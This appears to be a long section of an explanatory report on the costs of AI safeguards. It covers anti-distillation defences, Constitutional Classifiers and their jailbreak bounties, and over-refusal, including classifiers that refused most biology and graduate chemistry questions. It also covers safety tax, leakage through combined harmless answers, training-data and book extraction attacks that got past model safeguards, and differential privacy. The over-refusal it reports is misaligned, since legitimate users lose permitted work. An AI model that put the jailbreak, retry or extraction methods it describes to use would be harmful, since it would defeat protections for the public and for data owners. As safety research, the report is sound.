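Anthropic had announced its own results on 12 October, saying early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the same estimate as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The range is wide, because a 90% reduction leaves distillers with ten times as much data as a 99% reduction does.

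OpenAI's success rates measure how many of its staged attacks worked, while Anthropic's estimate measures how much text real distillers obtained. That amount could also fall because distillers gave up or went elsewhere. The estimate covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, but Anthropic had found in February that distillers also reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. The estimate also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise.

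Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published a false alarm rate. It says its defences, which include a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning, wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. An AI agent working through a long task may send 100 requests. If the errors were random, its chance of at least one wrongful block would be just under 10% at the 0.1% limit. The errors probably aren't random, because developers who ask a model to explain its decisions in detail are more likely to trigger such a classifier than people who ask for recipes. Anthropic also charges for the requests it blocks, and lists this among the drawbacks.

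Even so, a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for a reduction of at least 90% is a much better trade-off than most of the altered-output defences achieved. But all of Anthropic's new defences together produced that reduction, and one of them has a drawback that the false-alarm rate doesn't measure.

### Conversations that developers can't edit

A program that uses a language model usually sends the conversation so far along with each new request. Long conversations are expensive, so developers often replace old messages with a summary or shorten the results of earlier steps. They may also change the model's instructions partway through. The new defences restrict these changes for all developers, including those the provider has no reason to suspect.

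If a developer changes an earlier part of a conversation with OpenAI's newer models, the service discards the reasoning that came after that part. The model then has to think again, which uses more tokens, costs more and takes longer. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the answers can also get worse. OpenAI advises developers to only add to the end of a conversation, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool, which preserves the later reasoning.

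Anthropic introduced a similar rule in stages, which stops users from editing the material around a piece of reasoning during a conversation. It applied only to new accounts with Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the smaller 5.5 models, and then to every account that uses the programming interface with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges in its help pages that such edits have legitimate uses, and it offers other ways to make some of them. For a time, an older account worked a little like a correct key, because its owner avoided the restriction.

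In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would work "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". By October, it listed the changes it had required of some developers as a disadvantage. Developers who never edit past messages lose nothing, but those whose products depend on editing them may face weeks of rebuilding or permanently higher bills. The percentage of requests blocked doesn't measure either of these effects.

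### Reasoning that users can't read

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the tokens and need to see them when an AI agent works for a long time without supervision. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important.

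This is a real loss for the customers who use the models most heavily, but the November defences did not cause most of it. OpenAI was already showing users only summaries, and the new defences mainly stop people from getting around that restriction. A summary may still show that an agent has gone wrong, although the customer has to trust that it includes the relevant part. The provider can monitor the full reasoning for problems on the customer's behalf, but it doesn't know the customer's business as well.

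More detailed summaries also have a drawback, because the details that help a customer understand an agent's mistake are likely to help a competitor train a copy. OpenAI's experiment compared only one kind of summary with the full text. To choose a level of detail, a provider would need to know how longer summaries affect both the copy's ability and the customer's success at catching errors.

### Closed accounts and stricter rules

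OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for suspected distillation, according to 日本時事新聞, and the number rose sharply over the summer. The count doesn't separate out honest customers. Some people who buy access through resellers may lose it without having copied anything, because the resellers mix their requests with a distiller's. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. The resellers' customers were using an unauthorised service, so cutting them off isn't quite a false alarm.

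Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up false accounts. Groups that the companies had meant to help now face extra checks.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a less visible response, in which companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An honest customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why, and would have no reason to complain. In the October benchmark, altering text barely reduced what most copies learned, so there is little published evidence that companies would gain much from doing this.

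OpenAI tightened its usage policies on the day it published its defences. Customers may not use its models or their output to produce training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban also covers people who do this for someone else and train nothing themselves. Reselling direct access to the models now requires prior approval.

Rules like these can affect organizations well beyond the six companies in the government's advisory. The Ai2 researcher writes in Interconnects that the institute distills its Olmo models, built for open research, from both open and closed models. If other providers adopt and enforce the same terms, researchers who publish their models and methods will have to distill only from open models, while the largest companies can keep distilling their own.

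## Does resisting requests for dangerous information cause wrongful refusals?

Safeguards against dangerous questions also refuse harmless ones, at rates that vary widely. Anthropic's most efficient published filter against weapons questions flagged about one request in 2,000 during a month of ordinary traffic. An earlier filter blocked a quarter of the questions in a graduate-level chemistry set, and Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that blocked almost all biology requests.

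### Refusal training and classifiers

In refusal training, a provider rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. This changes the weights that the model uses for everything else, so it can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

A provider can also put separate classifiers around the model without changing it, the way SARLock adds a comparator beside an unchanged circuit. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. If neither classifier blocks the exchange, the user gets the model's full answer.

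A classifier scores how likely a request or answer is to be harmful, and the provider blocks any that score above a threshold it chooses. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Block scores above | Dangerous requests missed, per 1,000 | Harmless requests refused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 50 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches another 4.5% of dangerous requests, but also refuses another 3.6% of harmless ones. Because dangerous requests are rare, most refusals are wrongful even at a sensible threshold. If a million requests include ten dangerous ones, a threshold of 0.5 stops nine or ten of those and about 4,000 harmless requests. Reducing both missed dangerous requests and wrongful refusals requires a classifier that separates the two kinds of request better.

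### Two tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an input classifier and an output classifier on artificial examples. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and had a language model produce requests and answers for each. Including the permitted subjects made the classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because they learned the boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects more precisely.

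The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, attacks that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. They invited 405 people to look for one that worked on a prototype, offering up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service.

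Sharma and colleagues then built a more precise version that covered only chemical weapons. They tried many combinations of thresholds for its two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on long conversations from a public collection. In an automated test with attacks the classifiers had not seen in training, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% with refusal training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

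The long human test and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. A version of the improved classifiers that covered all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. It resisted a sample of the human attacks better than the prototype had, but the attackers had designed those attacks against the prototype. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

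### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little computation, monitors every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier that judges the request and answer together. A false alarm from the probe adds some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the probe can be very sensitive.

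The table compares this system with three others. An attack counts as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
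| One classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The researchers measured the final system's refusal rate on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. They ran the classifiers in the background without blocking anything and counted what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic estimates that this system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

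Anthropic says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original's, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, which refused only 0.073%, the reduction is about a third. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries, and a conversation can contain many queries.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is based on small numbers. At the first generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. No tester found an attack that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though this took substantial effort.

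Even so, the final system refused fewer requests, used much less computation and had a lower measured rate of successful attacks than the rebuilt first generation. Adjusting any one classifier's threshold to miss fewer attacks causes more wrongful refusals, but a better design can reduce both.

Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues used two kinds of attack on a model taking a science test, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A dangerous answer obtained this way is more likely to be wrong. The researchers warn that the loss varies a lot between attacks, so attackers can probably find some that reduce accuracy less.

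### Who gets refused

The average rate of wrongful refusals over all traffic is a poor measure of a chemist's risk of being wrongly refused, because most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry. Sharma and colleagues measured how often their chemical-weapons classifiers blocked different kinds of harmless material.

| Material | Stopped by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
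| Chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set | 1.5% |
| Chemistry messages from public chat logs | 3.4% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The first and third rows count only refusals beyond those the model made on its own. Among equally robust classifiers, larger ones made fewer mistakes on the two sets of exam questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the classifiers struggled to understand difficult chemistry, and that better classifiers should refuse it less often.

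Claude Fable 5 has broader safeguards than the 2025 system, and they affected outside tests in June 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the service scored 93.18% when an older model answered whatever Fable 5 refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so at least 37% of the questions must have triggered the safeguards. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

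Anthropic had chosen this deliberately. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In testing, this cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the safeguards, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

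Anthropic gives no before-and-after rate for missed attacks to compare with the 85% figure, though it says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could serve harmful or harmless purposes. The improvement could come partly from a more precise classifier and partly from a smaller safety margin, meaning that the classifier blocks fewer requests that are probably harmless.

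More capable models may need wider margins. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 in September because the model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields on Fable 5.2 in November.

### The costs of refusal training

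Refusal training also produces wrongful refusals. Of the chemistry messages from public chat logs, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The two methods therefore added about equally to refusals, but the classifiers gave much more protection in another of Sharma and colleagues' tests. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

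The comparison is rough because the chemistry test and the bounty test used different classifiers. The researchers also selected chat messages about chemistry, so a few of the refusals may have been justified. The 16% is low because attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, which left little harmful content for any model to reveal. Still, the results suggest that refusal training alone gave little protection against determined attackers in return for refusing harmless requests.

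Recent models wrongly refuse fewer requests, but they don't always resist harmful ones better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A trade-off would produce this pattern, though the models also differ in many other ways.

Refusal training can also make a model worse at questions it does answer. Researchers call this the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it using a model's reasoning performance before safety training, J(θ₀), and after it, J(θ):

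safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if performance falls, and zero otherwise.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason at length made them less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the study used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. The survey also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

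The survey defines this loss as inevitable, but the evidence comes from particular training methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss. During safety training, one freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning, and another uses safety examples with shorter reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. It aims to improve safety with no loss of general ability, which its definition of the loss allows. The 2025 survey found that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

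Classifiers avoid the safety tax because they don't change the model's weights, but they block some legitimate requests and add computing time.

### When one failure is enough

Someone looking for a dangerous fact may need only one answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts, this gives:

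| Attempts | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Keeping the chance of at least one failure below 1% over 10,000 attempts would require a failure rate of about one in a million per attempt. A provider that lowered its refusal threshold far enough to achieve this might also refuse many more harmless requests.

In a point-function lock such as SARLock, a wrong key gives a wrong output for only one input. A pirate can ignore that error because the chip's value lies in all the other inputs, and would be satisfied if 99.99% of outputs were correct. An attacker seeking dangerous information needs only one answer, so a safeguard that refuses 9,999 of 10,000 requests is not good enough.

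The attempts are unlikely to be independent. A failure rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt works once in 10,000 tries. It could also mean that one prompt in 10,000 works every time and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a failed prompt achieves nothing, but anyone who finds the working one can reuse and share it. The provider can also close the account of someone who keeps trying.

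*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) accounts for these differences by estimating, for each prompt, the probability that the model will produce a given harmful output. Most prompts have a tiny probability, so the overall risk depends on the few with the highest. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. This let them use a small test to forecast the risk for up to about a thousand times as many prompts, including the risk of help with dangerous chemical synthesis. A safeguard that passes a test with a few thousand prompts may therefore still fail once millions of people use the model, and the provider can estimate that risk beforehand.

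Such forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones, but an attacker who learns from each refusal writes different and more dangerous prompts. Testers spent about 1,700 hours in total on Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one high-risk attack, which took its finder 30 hours.

A single leak also matters less when the attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons project as a series of steps and assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, based on their most successful attacker. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%. They also argue that a non-expert couldn't tell which answers were right. But the steps are no longer independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who can retry a step has a better than 60% chance of getting a detailed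 answer. This is why both classifier studies scored attacks by how many questions they got the model to answer.

### Harmless answers that add up

A safeguard could block every harmful answer and still fail, because an attacker may be able to work out the forbidden information from answers that are harmless on their own. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that resisting jailbreaks is not enough, and that a safe model must also limit how much its answers reveal about forbidden subjects. In its experiments, combining permitted answers yielded more restricted knowledge than conventional jailbreaks did. The paper also proves that any defence with such a limit makes the model less useful.

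A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let A be the forbidden information and Y everything the model tells a user. The mutual information I(A; Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reduces the user's uncertainty about A. The provider requires that

I(A; Y) ≤ ε.

Suppose an honest user asks a harmless question whose correct answer, B, is related to A. If the user can read B off the model's response, the response reveals at least as much about A as B does, so I(A; Y) ≥ I(A; B). Whenever I(A; B) is greater than ε, the provider can't give the correct answer and stay within the limit, so it has to refuse, leave something out or sometimes answer wrongly.

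Suppose a forbidden procedure has 16 equally likely versions, so identifying the right one takes four bits of information. Four facts, each harmless alone, would each halve the number of possibilities. If the safeguard can reveal at most one bit about the procedure, a student who asks about all four facts will get one answer and three refusals.

Limiting each answer separately doesn't stop users from combining answers to learn A. For example, if A is the XOR of two random bits, one bit reveals nothing about A, but both together determine it. To prevent this, the provider would have to track everything each user has learned and account for users who share what they learn.

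Some medical research requires facts that could also help someone cause harm. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

How much the proof matters in practice depends on its assumptions. It assumes the provider knows which information is forbidden and how much each answer reveals about it, but nobody can calculate this reliably for ordinary text. The result also depends on what the attacker already knows. If a fact is in standard textbooks, an attacker learns little from hearing it, and refusing to state it mostly harms honest users.

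The argument also assumes that the attacker can draw every inference the answers support. A novice may not know which harmless questions to ask or how to combine the answers. An expert could do both, but may need less help from the model.

The proof applies most directly when a provider can't tell honest users from attackers. A provider that identifies its customers can set a looser limit for vetted researchers, though this depends on vetting them correctly. The proof shows that some loss must occur, but the loss needn't be large for most people. A strict limit could leave almost all conversations unaffected while making the model nearly useless to virologists, which is roughly what happened with Fable 5.

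### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. The developer then has no threshold to set, and a jailbreak can reveal less. This is especially useful for models with public weights, because anyone who runs such a model can switch off its classifiers or train away its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on data without material related to biological weapons. These models knew much less about the subject. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. The paper reports no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

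That result doesn't rule out a loss for biologists, whose questions are related to the removed material. A filter that removes a virology paper removes it for vaccine developers too, and a model that lacks the information can't give it to an approved user. That user may get a vague or wrong answer instead of the visible refusal a classifier would have produced, so a count of wrongful refusals would miss the loss.

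The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Legitimate researchers can therefore get around the filter by providing papers they are entitled to read, much as a correct key restores the missing part of a stripped-functionality lock. An attacker who has those papers can do this too, which limits the protection.

Filtering may work less well for skills than for facts. Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary software work. Reducing hacking skill would also affect defenders, who use it to find flaws before attackers do.

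Sharma and colleagues prefer classifiers partly because filtering training data is inflexible. If a classifier blocks too much, the provider can rewrite its rules and retrain it within weeks, as Anthropic did for biology in August. A developer that filters out too much has to teach the model the missing material, and it's hard to make a model forget material that the filter missed.

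## Does preventing the extraction of training data make a model less accurate?

Training language models with differential privacy, which provably limits what anyone can learn about a single training example, makes them considerably less accurate. Google's VaultGemma, the largest open model trained this way from scratch when it came out in September 2025, scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a similar model trained normally. In smaller models, accuracy drops mainly for rare examples and under-represented groups. Removing duplicates from the training data, or making a finished model forget parts of it, reduces accuracy less but leaves much of the data recoverable.

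### Memorisation and extraction

A language model has memorised a passage if its weights store it in some form. Someone extracts the passage by getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the other 50.

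A 50-token match is about 37 words long, so it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) chose this length in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* after comparing new articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

Shorter matches can wrongly suggest memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 10-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 7.5% of those it had trained on, and it reproduced comparable ones it had never seen about a quarter as often because the text was predictable.

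The same kind of comparison can reveal memorised text that an attacker could not feasibly extract. For some books, a 10⁻²⁷ chance that Llama 3.1 70B would produce a particular 50-token passage was enough to show memorisation, because the chance for comparable unseen text was even lower. An attacker would need about 10²⁷ attempts to see such a passage. Failing to extract a passage is therefore no evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

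### A chat model that seemed private

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. In ordinary use, it appeared to repeat training text about 50 times less often than any earlier model. Under an attack they developed, it did so 150 times more often than in ordinary use, making it the least private model they had studied. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

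The researchers then gave the model ordinary prompts containing the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had produced all of them when attacked. A related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation completed 75%, so chat training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

A low failure rate in ordinary tests doesn't measure resistance to an attacker, because the tests average over a fixed set of prompts, while an attacker searches for prompts that make the model fail. Designers of logic locks made a similar mistake when they estimated resistance by assuming that a solver picks its inputs at random.

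The 2023 attack worked only on that model, but researchers have since extracted much longer texts from others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 11 copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. At best, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two.

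That book is an extreme case. Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. All four models are more than a year old, so the figures don't show how well current models resist extraction.

Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) reported a more general result in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*: further training made three leading models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial models, disputes that figure because it counts matches as short as five words and because the prompts may have given away some of the text. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

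### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy doesn't require the developer to predict how an attacker will ask. It limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example, and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

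Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget, ε, limits the factor by which one example can change the probability of any result. This limit is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. Developers typically set δ below one divided by the number of training examples, according to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025). If ε and δ were both zero, no example could have any effect, so the model would learn nothing.

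Suppose a single training example contains a random ten-digit number. A model trained without that example could produce the number only by chance, with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million answers. If ε is 2, the probability for a model trained with the example is at most 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ. This limit holds for any prompts the attacker uses.

It also holds for an attacker who has the model's weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that this is a drawback for a company that lets customers see only outputs, because the company gives up accuracy to protect against a stronger attacker than it faces.

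### How private training works

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient (the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error fastest) and moves the weights slightly in that direction. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) describes DP-SGD, the standard private version.

1. The program picks a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each example.
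2. It clips the gradients. Any gradient longer than a limit C shrinks to length C, so no example can have more than a fixed influence.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
4. It adds the privacy spent on this step to a running total. Training has to end before the total exceeds the budget.

With gᵢ for the gradient of example i and B for the batch size, the weights move in the direction opposite to

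(1/B) × (sum of gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one example's contribution. It doesn't grow with the batch size, so the model still learns a pattern that thousands of examples share, but not a detail that occurs in only one.

Larger batches therefore reduce the harm from noise, but they require more computation. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) advises developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy. Computing separate gradients also slows training. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, 30 passes through a set of nature photographs took eight hours with ordinary training and about four days with private training.

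### VaultGemma

VaultGemma has a billion parameters and was trained on batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model essentially doesn't learn it.

The guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and each copy counts separately, so the limiting factor for a sequence that occurs seven times could rise from 7.4 to 7.4⁷, or about 1.2 million. A long document also spans several sequences, and a person's private details may appear in many documents.

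To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It continued none of them exactly, or even to within a 10% difference from the original text. The earlier Gemma models they tested for comparison, all trained without differential privacy, had each memorised a detectable amount. VaultGemma's result is supported by the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy as well as by the test.

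The report compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
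| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma, its privately trained model, and Gemma 3 is smallest on questions about social situations and largest on factual questions, where VaultGemma gets less than a third of Gemma 3's score. Private training may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older design and training methods of Gemma 2.

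A year later, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) used VaultGemma to study private training from scratch in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had several models write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific subjects, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those by Gemma 2 2B, which learned from the same data but is twice as large. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those Wikipedia articles existed. On AI subjects, VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 (43.2% against 27.7%) but was still behind the other Gemma models.

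VaultGemma produced false claims about what it had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong ones more likely.

Developers can reduce the loss by training on public text in the ordinary way and using differential privacy only for sensitive data added later. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with an older model, GPT-J, the model kept its earlier knowledge but learned little new. Its score on AI subjects rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary training, but only to 33.8% with differential privacy at ε = 16, and it did not rise at ε = 8. This approach also leaves the original training data unprotected.

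### Why rare examples matter

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, over 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those repeated 60 times per pass. These thresholds come from a small experiment. VaultGemma, trained with far more data and much larger batches, did learn some facts at ε = 2, but it too learned only what its training data repeated.

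Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Collections of images and text usually have a long tail, meaning they contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. A set of bird photographs might include thousands of sparrows and only one picture of another species. To recognise that species again, a classifier has to remember that picture's label.

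Feldman measures how far a model has memorised an example's label as

Pr[correct label after training with the example] − Pr[correct label after training without it].

An example that appears only once among n training examples may belong to a kind that makes up about 1/n of future cases, so memorising it will help. Or it may be an outlier that never recurs. The two look the same during training, so a learner has to memorise both to get the best accuracy.

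Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of example. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fits the data poorly has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. With ten classes, the best possible learner would be wrong about 15% of the time.

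Differential privacy rules out much of this memorisation. Suppose a classifier that hasn't trained on an example can only guess among ten possible labels, so it has a 10% chance of being right. With ε = 0.5, training on the example can raise that chance to at most about 16.5%, plus δ.

However, the theorem is about labels and doesn't show that a language model has to memorise whole passages. Differential privacy also limits memorisation in the same way regardless of what an example contains, even though a rare bird's name is useful to other people and a stranger's phone number almost never is. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far theoretical results like Feldman's apply to typical datasets, but *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples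 can also help a model deal with new combinations of them.

### Who loses accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured which classes lose the most accuracy under private training. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits after removing all but 500 of the 8s, with about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, the classifier recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With private training at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

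Clipping and noise caused this in combination, since with either one alone the classifier recognised 93% of 8s. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were longer than those of the common digits because the classifier had more to learn from them. Clipping therefore shortened the gradients of the 8s most, leaving them too small to stand out from the noise.

The researchers found the same pattern for people. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in standard English. In both tests, the group that lost more accuracy made up less than 2% of the training data.

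Two later papers derive this effect mathematically for small networks. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error is significantly larger on rare examples than overall. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds that the harm from privacy shrinks as a group's share of the data grows.

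A group's size isn't the only cause of the inequality. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test on nature photographs, the privately trained model did well on reptiles even though the training data had few pictures of them. Demelius and colleagues found that the inequality depends on the dataset and the accuracy measure. Adjusting the training settings specifically for privacy sometimes reduced it, but not reliably.

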